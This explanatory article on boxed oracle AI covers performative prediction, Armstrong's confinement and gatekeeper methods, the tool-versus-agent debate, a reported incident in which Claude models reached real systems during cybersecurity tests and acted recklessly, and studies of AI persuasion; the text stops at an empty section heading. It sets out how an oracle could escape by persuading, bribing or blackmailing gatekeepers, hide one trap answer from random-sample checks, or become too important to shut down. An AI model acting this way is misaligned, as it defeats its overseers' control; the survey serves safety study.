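# Boxed oracle AI: letting a system affect the world only through people who read its predictions

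## What a boxed oracle is, and what the single channel is supposed to guarantee

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers or predictions. A user might ask how likely a bank is to fail this year and receive a probability, or ask how a disease will spread and receive a few paragraphs. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

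The usual contrast is with an agent, a system that chooses actions for the effects they will have. An agent given the question about the bank, along with control of an account there, can move the money, email the regulator, or write and run a program. An oracle only returns its forecast, and the money stays where it is until a person moves it. The box keeps the oracle to this role through physical and software isolation that closes every other route out of the system. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a boxed AI as one that can affect its surroundings only by answering questions over a single output channel. Those answers go to a reader, and the reader channel is the path from a prediction, through a person who reads it and acts, to the event that people later observe.

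Writers define "oracle" in slightly different ways. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) mean a system that makes forecasts and does not autonomously pursue goals. Armstrong and O'Rourke define an oracle only by its output, then assume the worst case, in which its goal is to escape. Their definition is safer to reason from, because people can check a system's output far more easily than its goals. The LessWrong entry also recounts Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an oracle without goals is close to a contradiction. He argues that a system that picks the few correct beliefs out of the many wrong ones is already optimising for something, and that more computing power would help it do so. A system could plausibly select beliefs this way without trying to seize resources, but the argument is still a fair warning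 against inferring harmless motives from a harmless output format.

### One path from the answer to the world

Suppose the box is perfect. A prediction p can then change an observation o only by changing what readers do. Write a for the reader's action, and the chance of o once someone announces p is

$$P(o \mid do(p)) = \sum_a P(a \mid p)\,P(o \mid a).$$

The formula takes each action a that the reader might take, multiplies the chance that the reader takes it after seeing p by the chance that it leads to o, and adds up the results. The notation do(p) means that somebody sets the prediction to p, rather than observing that it is p. This matters because a gloomy forecast and a bank failure often share a cause, a weak bank, so failures would tend to follow gloomy forecasts even if nobody read the forecasts. The formula holds the bank's condition and other background circumstances fixed and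 counts only what the announcement causes. It works only if a covers everything readers do in response, including forwarding the answer or typing it into another machine.

Influence is how much the probability of an outcome changes when the announced prediction changes. In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, Kopec (2011) argued for a similar probabilistic view, in which a prediction is reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event, even if this doesn't turn a false prediction into a true one.

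A public forecast can make a bank run more likely solely by alarming the depositors who read it. A simple model treats the depositors as one representative reader, whose probability of withdrawing equals the share of depositors who withdraw. This is crude, because in a real panic each withdrawal encourages the next. In this example, a run has probability 0.8 if the reader withdraws and 0.05 otherwise, and an alarming forecast raises the share who withdraw from 0.1 to 0.4. The chance of a run before the forecast is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. Afterward it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.35, nearly three times as high.

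No forecast could push the chance of a run above 0.8 or below 0.05, because the formula is a weighted average and the forecast controls only the weights. In general, an oracle can bring about only those distributions of outcomes that some mix of human actions could produce. The size of its effect is also limited. The forecast moved 0.3 of the probability from staying to withdrawing, so it could change the chance of a run by at most 0.3, and it actually changed it by 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.225. With any number of possible actions, influence is at most the total probability that the prediction shifts from some actions to others, because each P(o | a) lies between 0 and 1.

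These limits are real but weaker than they sound. The cap ties the oracle's influence to the change in readers' behaviour, but the formula doesn't limit how much that behaviour can change. A forecast that frightens every depositor raises the chance of a run to 0.8. And "what some mix of human actions could bring about" includes everything people could do if they knew how, such as making a poison from a recipe, and the purpose of an oracle is to tell people things they don't know.

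One of those human actions is letting the system out, and Armstrong and O'Rourke build their model around it. Their oracle has a list of possible outputs, at least one of which eventually leads to its release, and it receives the highest possible reward for escaping. Any intelligent oracle would therefore choose an output that frees it. They chose this assumption because they reasoned that a design that is safe in the hardest case will also be safe in easier ones. Once "release it" is among the actions in the formula, P(o | a) for that action covers whatever a free system could do, so the weighted average rules out very little.

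### Three separate claims about safety

The restriction to one channel might make a system safer in three ways, which are easy to run together and can fail independently.

The box takes away the system's direct means of action. With no network connection and no machinery to control, the system cannot transfer money or copy itself to another computer, however capable it is. Engineers can test this by inspecting the hardware and software, without knowing anything about the system's goals. If the box leaks, the answer can affect the world in ways that bypass the reader, and the formula no longer applies.

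It also means that a person has to decide whether to act on the answer, and that person can wait, ask for a second opinion or do nothing. How much this helps depends on how well people judge a text while it is influencing them. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention that a skilled oracle might win over its controllers through feigned benevolence, blackmail or bribery. They add that its answers might change the world subtly, in ways that lead to its release. A sceptical reader is not much help against that, since each answer may look sensible.

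Finally, the restriction makes influence easier to model. An agent with many tools can affect an event by many routes, and an analyst would have to trace them all. With a single reader channel, the analyst has to estimate only how people respond to a prediction and what their responses lead to. The hardest part of the modelling remains, however. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the risk difficult to model, in part because it is unclear how easily answers can manipulate people. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that a prediction's power to alter its target depends on its reach, its acceptance and its relevance to people. These all vary between forecasts, so an estimate made for one kind of question may not apply to another. Economists had already studied how predictions affect events through their readers for decades before anyone proposed limiting an AI to that channel.

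### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that any forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Forecasts of natural events don't have this problem. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the self-fulfilling prophecy, which *Performative Paternalism* illustrates with a prominent economist who makes a bank run likelier by announcing that one is likely. Forecasts can also defeat themselves. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, starts from a standard example in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat, the growers believe it and use their land for other purposes, and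 the glut never arrives.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, gave the first formal reply to this pessimism. They distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect on events, from a public one, and asked when a public prediction could come true despite people's reactions to it. They defined a reaction function f(p) as the true probability of the event once somebody has announced p, which is P(o | do(p)) in the notation above. A correct public prediction is a fixed point of this function, where f(p) = p, so the announced probability is still right after everyone has reacted to it. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election forecasts in the same year.

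Suppose the share of the bank's depositors who withdraw rises linearly with the forecast, from 0.1 when the forecast is zero to 0.4 when it is 0.5, and stays at 0.1 if nobody sees a forecast. The chance of a run after a forecast of p is published is then given by the reaction function f(p) = 0.125 + 0.45p. A forecaster who publishes nothing can correctly believe that the chance is 0.125, but publishing that number raises the chance to about 0.181. A published forecast of 0.5 is too high, because the chance is then 0.35. Solving p = 0.125 + 0.45p gives about 0.227, which is the forecast that will be correct if published.

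Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a forecast p with f(p) = p exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps as the forecast gradually changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove this for a single probability as a drawing exercise, using a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. A pencil tracing f from the left edge to the right, without leaving the square or lifting off the paper, must touch the diagonal, where f(p) = p. For several quantities at once, the result follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

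So Morgenstern's general impossibility claim was wrong. But the proof shows only that a correct number exists, not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding it requires knowing the whole reaction function, including how far readers believe the forecast. In the bank example, if half the depositors ignore the forecast, the correct public number drops from 0.227 to about 0.161. To get public predictions right, an oracle therefore needs to understand banks and also have a good model of its readers and its own reputation among them, which a manipulator would need too. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that unless the public prediction draws on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies.

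Harel attacks the assumption of continuity. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so it cannot vary smoothly. This objection has less force against an oracle that announces probabilities, because the chance of winning can vary smoothly even when the vote count cannot. Harel's other cases are harder to dismiss. People read forecasts as round numbers, and shoppers treat $40 very differently from $39.99. If an event has probability 0.7 after any forecast below 0.5 and probability 0.3 after any forecast of 0.5 or more, no announced probability is correct. Readers may also want the forecast to fail. Grunberg and Modigliani compared that case to a game of matching coins in which one player must show first, and thought it had little practical importance. Harel disagrees, and suggests that firms under price controls may deliberately create shortages to discredit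 the official who set the price.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, handles the jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. In the example with the jump at 0.5, if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.5, the event happens half the time, almost exactly matching the average forecast. Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find such randomised rules efficiently from data, without assuming continuity, and that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. This standard is looser than a fixed point because it requires errors to cancel only on average across a chosen collection of tests. In the coin-toss example, each single announcement is still off by about 0.2.

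### Several correct answers, and the trouble with choosing

A reaction function can have more than one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and the chance of a run after the forecast p is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts would be correct if published. Requiring accuracy therefore does not determine which one to publish, even though the bank would probably survive after one and probably fail after another.

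Several crossings can occur with self-fulfilling forecasts in particular. If a higher forecast always lowers the chance of the event, as when drivers avoid a road that the traffic service calls busy, a continuous curve slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once. When a higher forecast raises the chance, the curve slopes upwards and may cross several times. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, concludes that the concern should be how one of several self-fulfilling answers is chosen, because a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule makes that choice. Heitzig does not object to influence as such, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers.

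Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as a standard of honesty. If the announced probability can be far from the true chance after the announcement, a reader can conclude nothing from it. But readers sometimes want a forecast to turn out wrong. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, someone who asks an oracle to identify future dangers hopes the warnings will prevent them.

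The standard way to reward honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting exactly what it believes. One such rule penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster that believes the chance is 0.3 minimises its expected penalty by forecasting 0.3, which gives 0.21, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 0.5. This guarantee depends on the forecast not affecting the outcome. If an event's chance always equals the forecast, a forecast of 0.5 is correct but has an expected penalty of 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 is also correct and has no penalty. A forecaster that maximises its score therefore has a reason to prefer a world in which the event is certain or impossible. Perdomo proves more generally that predictions can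 match outcomes on every test applied and still have the largest expected error of any predictor compared, when each is judged on the outcomes it brings about.

Machine learning had mostly ignored all this until 2020, when Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework of performative prediction, meaning prediction in which the announcement changes the thing predicted. Ordinary training theory assumes a fixed source of data. Here the data depend on the model in use, and a "distribution map" D takes each model θ to the data that result from deploying it. The error that counts is the error of θ on D(θ), which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split into two parts. If φ is the model in use now,

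$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

A new model can reduce the first part by fitting the present world better, which is learning. It can reduce the bracketed part by moving the world to where its errors are smaller, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. A model is performatively optimal if it makes the total as small as possible through any combination of learning and steering. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data produced by deploying it, which is the machine-learning counterpart of a fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the data a model sees there never contradict it, even if another model would do better in the world that its own deployment would create.

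Developers commonly deal with shifting data by retraining. In the bank example, this corresponds to publishing a forecast, observing the result, publishing that result as the next forecast, and repeating. With the straight-line reaction function, a forecaster who starts at 0.125 will then publish 0.181, 0.207 and 0.218, and eventually settle at 0.227. With the three-way function of Oesterheld and colleagues, the same procedure ends at 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6 and at 0.9 from any above it. The first forecast then decides whether the bank is likely to survive, even though nobody has tried to cause a bank run or tampered with the box.

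## The plain boxed question-answerer, and how deployed systems departed from it

In the simplest oracle design, people build a capable system, isolate it, ask it questions and read the answers, without any special scoring rule or unusual training. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed this design, and various additions to it, in *Thinking inside the box*. Armstrong covered the same methods more briefly in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013). He assumed that the oracle might be far more intelligent than its builders and have goals that conflict with theirs, and asked how much safety they could still get by confining it.

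Armstrong suggested boxing the machine in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and giving it as little control as possible over anything with moving parts. Explosives could surround the cage, with a gatekeeper ready to set them off, and the whole installation could sit in a concrete bunker. He preferred crude barriers to clever ones because he thought an oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock but couldn't break down a wall without limbs.

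The builders would look for gatekeepers, the people who talk to the oracle, who are hard to corrupt. They could allow the oracle to answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow down any attempt to talk its way out. They could also reset it after each run to make long plans harder to carry out. Armstrong expected less from withholding information from the oracle, because it learns something about the people asking from every question, and they cannot work out how much a more intelligent system would infer.

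Gatekeepers can also check answers. Armstrong suggested asking only questions that people could eventually solve themselves, then thoroughly checking a random sample of the answers. Gatekeepers have to choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it can't behave well only on the tests. He thought a thousand checked answers would give a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness, however many questions people asked.

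Random sampling can catch common faults. If 0.3% of answers were bad, a random thousand would all pass only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). Sampling is much less effective against rare faults. If an oracle gives a million answers and one is a trap, a sample of a thousand has a one in a thousand chance of including it, and an oracle trying to escape might need only one. The method also excludes the questions people most need help with, the ones they can't solve. Armstrong later used random selection instead to pick the occasions when nobody reads the answer.

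### Why an oracle might be easier to make safe

Armstrong thought oracles were worth building despite these gaps. A box that only blocks physical escape still removes many of the ways a system could affect the world, especially if the system would otherwise have access to factories. His more interesting argument is that people with different values can agree on what to specify for an oracle. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each give an autonomous AI different values and consider a different AI safe, but they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

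Armstrong estimated that a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle, because a group's values require a long description. He measured difficulty roughly by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing, and told readers not to take the estimate too literally.

The argument works best for questions with short answers. A full reply to "How can the government prevent a bank run?" might contain a thousand true sentences, and the oracle has to choose the ten that a minister will read. The right choice depends on what the minister cares about, so the oracle has to take values into account. Later in the same paper, Armstrong wrote that designing provably harmless goals for an oracle is not much simpler than designing them for a free AI. This is compatible with the earlier argument if accuracy is easy to describe and harmlessness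 is not, but then an accurate oracle may still be unsafe.

Training the oracle with human feedback would avoid having to write all this down. But Armstrong argued that the oracle would learn which responses earn rewards and build a detailed model of the people giving them, which would give it practice at social engineering. He called his survey of control methods a generally discouraging exercise, but still recommended steering research on highly intelligent AI towards oracles.

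### Oracles, genies and advisers

Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace summarised in *Superintelligence 15* (2014) for an online reading group. He compared oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next one, and "sovereigns", which act in the world on their own, perhaps in pursuit of long-range goals. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle with superhuman ability. Bostrom thought that each type could more or less imitate the others, so they differ in how people control them rather than in what they could ultimately achieve. For example, people could do much of a genie's work by following an oracle's blueprints. He suggested that builders who intend to confine a genie tightly anyway might do better to ask for blueprints instead.

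Even an oracle that nobody trusts can be useful if its answers are hard to find but easy to check. Someone who cannot factor a huge number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them. But most of what people want from an oracle can't be checked this easily. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, but identifies no way to use that ability to save the world.

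Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists Bostrom's other worries, including that an oracle's understanding of "staying inside the box" might shift as it learns more about the world. Its answers might lead users to ask easier questions, or it might simplify the world to make it easier to predict. An oracle that works perfectly can also serve a malicious owner. Bostrom saw no obvious way to rank the types by safety, since an oracle may leave a great deal of power with the person who gets to ask.

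Luke Muehlhauser published a different classification in 2012, drawing on a draft by Daniel Dewey. According to LessWrong's entry, he separated oracles that have goals from systems that merely compute outputs, and divided the latter into advisors, question-answerers and predictors. If asked about a troubled bank, an advisor might recommend closing its branches on Friday, a question-answerer might report how much cash the bank holds, and a predictor would give the probability of a run. The advisor needs human values to decide what people should do. A question-answerer is hard to keep separate from an advisor, because people can request a recommendation by asking a factual question, such as "What would stop the run?"

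Modern language models have passed through all three categories. Initial training on text makes them predictors, further training turns them into question-answerers, and users then ask them what to do.

### An answer is already an action

Critics of the plain oracle object that giving an answer is itself an action with effects. The LessWrong entry states this objection most strongly for an oracle with goals. Such a system receives questions and sends out answers, so it is not cut off from the world. If it is intelligent enough to affect the world deeply through those channels, it can be safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human goals. But anyone who could build a system with such goals could also build a safe unboxed agent, so they would not need the box.

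Armstrong described several ways an oracle's answers could do harm. It could offer its gatekeepers a world without poverty or disease, or play on rivalries between them. It could supply a brilliant technology with a flaw that nobody can detect. Even without deceiving anyone, it could give good answers for so long that it becomes too important to the economy for anyone to dare turn it off. In informal role-play experiments, people playing the AI have sometimes talked a gatekeeper into releasing them, though this is weaker evidence than the later controlled studies of persuasion.

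One reply is that "fully compatible goals" is too high a standard. A bunker stops the oracle from building a transmitter, though not from persuading people, and the builders can add checks on its answers. Each precaution removes some of the danger. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that boxing is pointless, but it gives no reason to think the remaining danger is small.

Armstrong also proposed using a technique called utility indifference to make an oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people. In this technique, designers adjust a system's goals so that it gains nothing from how one particular chance event turns out. The later counterfactual oracle drew on this idea.

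A more radical reply is that a question-answerer need not have goals about the world. Yudkowsky had already argued against this in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He observed that someone who answers "7:30" when asked the time doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal, but they had to buy a watch, want to answer, and look at the watch. The example shows that answering takes purposeful work, but not that the person cares what the questioner does next, which is the kind of goal that would make an oracle manipulative.

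### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took up this reply in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky worked. A LessWrong post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces the relevant part. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a "tool". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow or ignore that route, or change the settings. Deceiving the user would serve no purpose, because Google Maps isn't designed to get them to go anywhere.

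In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from what follows in most or all modern software, and so could choose either version. He distinguished a tool, which has no motives to contain, from a boxed oracle, which he understood as a hostile agent that people hope to hold captive.

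Karnofsky also answered objections he expected. A tool that needs more data, he wrote, can recommend collecting it and explain why. If programmers want the tool to improve its own code, they can stop the process after a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway to gain power quickly. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore theories of safe AI, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

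A commenter on the post noticed that the calculation is ambiguous, because the program might predict either what happens if people carry out a plan or what happens if it displays the plan. Suppose plan X is worth 10 if carried out and plan Y is worth 6, but only 20% of readers would accept X, while 90% would accept Y. A rejected plan is worth nothing. If the program predicts the result of carrying out each plan, it compares 10 with 6 and displays X. If it predicts the result of displaying each plan, it compares 0.2 × 10 = 2 with 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and displays Y.

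The second program chooses plans partly for how persuasive they are, and it would also benefit from wording them more persuasively, even though no programmer told it to manipulate anyone. So whether Karnofsky's tool is as harmless as he thought depends on a detail of the prediction step that he didn't specify.

Yudkowsky made a broader version of this criticism in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that somebody has to turn the simple English instruction "just make suggestions" into mathematics, including a rule for choosing explanations. A rule that rewards only good outcomes might favour a useful falsehood. Rewarding accurate beliefs can also be dangerous, as Yudkowsky showed with an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets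 rid of the disease at no cost. The prediction is self-fulfilling, so the system has told the patient nothing that turns out to be false.

Yudkowsky accepted that a planning oracle might be the best design, but he objected that this wasn't obvious and that building one safely would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

Google Maps is also less passive than Karnofsky's example suggests. As Branwen points out, driving directions are meant to be followed, and when many drivers follow them, the traffic changes. Directions that are best for each driver separately can make everyone's journey slower, an effect known as Braess's paradox. The software can therefore help to cause a traffic jam even though, as Karnofsky rightly said, it has no wish to cause one.

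### Answers that skip the reader

All these arguments assume that a person reads the answer and decides what to do. The formula for the reader channel likewise assumed that an answer changes an outcome only by changing what readers do. Suppose a bank clerk asks an oracle for a program to reconcile the day's accounts, and runs whatever comes back. The clerk does the same thing for every answer, so by the earlier limit the oracle's influence should be zero. But one program balances the accounts and another empties them. The outcome now depends on the answer p even when the reader's action a stays the same:

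$$P(o \mid do(p)) = \sum_a P(a \mid p)\,P(o \mid a, p).$$

If the clerk runs a program with probability 0.9 whatever it contains, replacing a harmless program with a harmful one can raise the chance of a theft by 0.9 without any change in the clerk's behaviour. An analyst could make the original formula correct by counting "run the harmless program" and "run the harmful program" as different actions, but the clerk would not know which action they were taking, so their judgement would no longer protect anyone.

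People can also read an answer without being able to judge it. Yudkowsky gave the example of an oracle that recommends a DNA sequence and says the resulting protein cures cancer. Scientists could read the whole sequence and still be unable to tell whether the claim is true. The only explanation might be a calculation too large for anyone to follow, like the billions of positions a chess computer examines before choosing a move. Having a person simply approve the sequence adds very little, but laboratory tests would help because they check what the protein does without requiring anyone to understand the calculation.

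An answer can also go straight to another program. For example, a central bank's software might lend a struggling bank emergency cash whenever an oracle puts the chance of a run on the bank above 0.3. If a run has probability 0.4 without the cash and 0.1 with it, no forecast can be correct. Any forecast up to 0.3 leaves the true chance at 0.4, and any higher forecast reduces it to 0.1. Human readers respond in many different ways, which tends to make the outcome change smoothly with the forecast. A program with a fixed threshold makes the outcome jump, which can leave no correct forecast, and it responds before anyone can ask whether the forecast makes sense.

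### Why developers turned tools into agents

Branwen argued that competition would push people out of the process. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to prepare a trade and a person takes ten minutes to approve it. Making the AI ten times faster cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11, and no further improvement to the AI can bring it below 10. Removing the approval cuts it from 11 minutes to one. By Amdahl's law, the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. The faster the AI becomes, the larger the share of the total time its owner saves by removing the person.

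Customers also usually want results rather than advice. A traveller asks for directions in order to reach a destination, and would be happier to get there without driving. People who stay involved tend to check the system's output less as they come to trust it, and their involvement may eventually make the results worse. Branwen describes how chess players who worked with computers at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves that it suggested. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by mistakes that the humans had introduced.

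Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. He offered a simple proof that an agent can always match a tool. If action doesn't help, the agent can limit itself to communicating. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. It also doesn't account for the damage the agent might do while learning, which is the reason for preferring a tool. Branwen acknowledged that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the shift from tools to agents, but he expected the pressure for it to continue.

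*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a wide range of services rather than a single powerful agent. For a while, ChatGPT also seemed to support Karnofsky's picture. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, it gave broadly useful answers without any explicit instruction to maximise something in the world, and it could do little except return text. But it was never a boxed oracle in Armstrong's sense, because it was open to the public rather than limited to carefully chosen gatekeepers, and OpenAI had trained it with human feedback, which Armstrong had warned would teach an oracle about the people rewarding it.

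The text-only stage was short. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing.

A model that uses tools in this way still produces only text. Some of that text follows a format that the surrounding software treats as a command, such as a request to open a web page. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces more text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. So a model can meet the literal definition of an oracle, since it only gives answers, while the complete system acts as an agent because software, rather than a person, receives those answers and acts on them.

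Karnofsky was therefore right that developers could separate calculation from execution, but that separation also made the two easy to reconnect. Companies reconnected them and sold the resulting agents as ordinary consumer products, whereas Karnofsky had imagined that the people who did this would be defying conventional wisdom in a race for power.

Some personal agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect. If an agent can act without asking each time, the user makes the important decision when connecting an account, before the agent has proposed any particular email or purchase. An email from the agent also has a human reader, but that person didn't ask a question and may not know that an AI wrote the message. Such an agent still affects the world through people who read its output, but it can also do so in several ways that a plain oracle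 can't.

### Isolation that was not there

A box can also fail because people wrongly believe it is closed. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations while being tested as hacking agents, not oracles. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models were connected to the open internet. Anthropic later specified that the cause was a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

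According to TechSpot, Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security". In a September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved in a misaligned way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

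## How far text alone moves the people who read it

If the box holds, an oracle can affect the world only by changing what its readers do. Nobody can yet measure how much a system far more intelligent than its readers would change their behavior, but researchers have measured how much ordinary language models change people's opinions, donations and forecasts.

### Political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved the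 average rating 11.8 points compared with a control group.

A boxed oracle might give a single written answer instead of holding a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word message from the same kind of model. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than the message, a gap of 2.94 points, so the message alone must have moved people about 7 points. Removing the conversation removed about a third of the effect. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI-written messages changed readers' attitudes, in three experiments with 4,829 people. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or personally tailored messages over a generic one.

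The instruction to supply facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point. The effect of facts and evidence makes it harder to regard an oracle as a harmless source of information.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. Another model was no more persuasive when told to make things up. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

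Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the first model wrote at least a dozen replies, and the second picked the one that participants would see. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat an older version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that a developer who combined the best methods could move people by 15.9 points on average and opponents by 26.5, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate. For oracles, the selection step matters most, because any process that chooses among answers by their effect on readers could make them more persuasive, even if nobody intended that.

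In a companion study on elections by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, 2,306 US citizens stated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, then chatted with a model that argued for one of them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, models moved opposition voters about 10 points.

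Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chats seldom changed how Americans planned to vote. But in Canada and Poland, roughly one respondent in ten switched their stated vote, according to one of the researchers in The Star's *Studies* (2025). The models made mostly accurate claims, but were less accurate when they argued for right-leaning candidates.

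Roughly one-third of the effect in the election study remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). In the British study, the share was 36% to 42%.

A 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. The 6,923 participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching against the AI and still lost. They matched the AI only when the researchers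 slowed it to human writing speed and limited its replies to about 50 words.

### From opinions to actions

People often change an opinion without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured actions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026). They had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

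These figures are easier to use than attitude scores because they estimate how much probability the text shifted from one action to another, and that shift limits the text's influence on anything that follows. They also suggest that attitude scores are a poor substitute for measuring actions. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the correlations between the two effects (0.05 and 0.18) were indistinguishable from zero. In the second study, telling the AI to give facts about the issue produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies tested, though it still added 16.2 points.

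Opinions changed mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. If the same is true of gatekeepers, the easiest one to influence would be someone who already half wants to release the system, and a test of whether an oracle can change people's minds might miss that risk.

The result was similar for donations. In the last of the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

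Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, they found no remaining effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversations. The AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

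### Forecasts and advice

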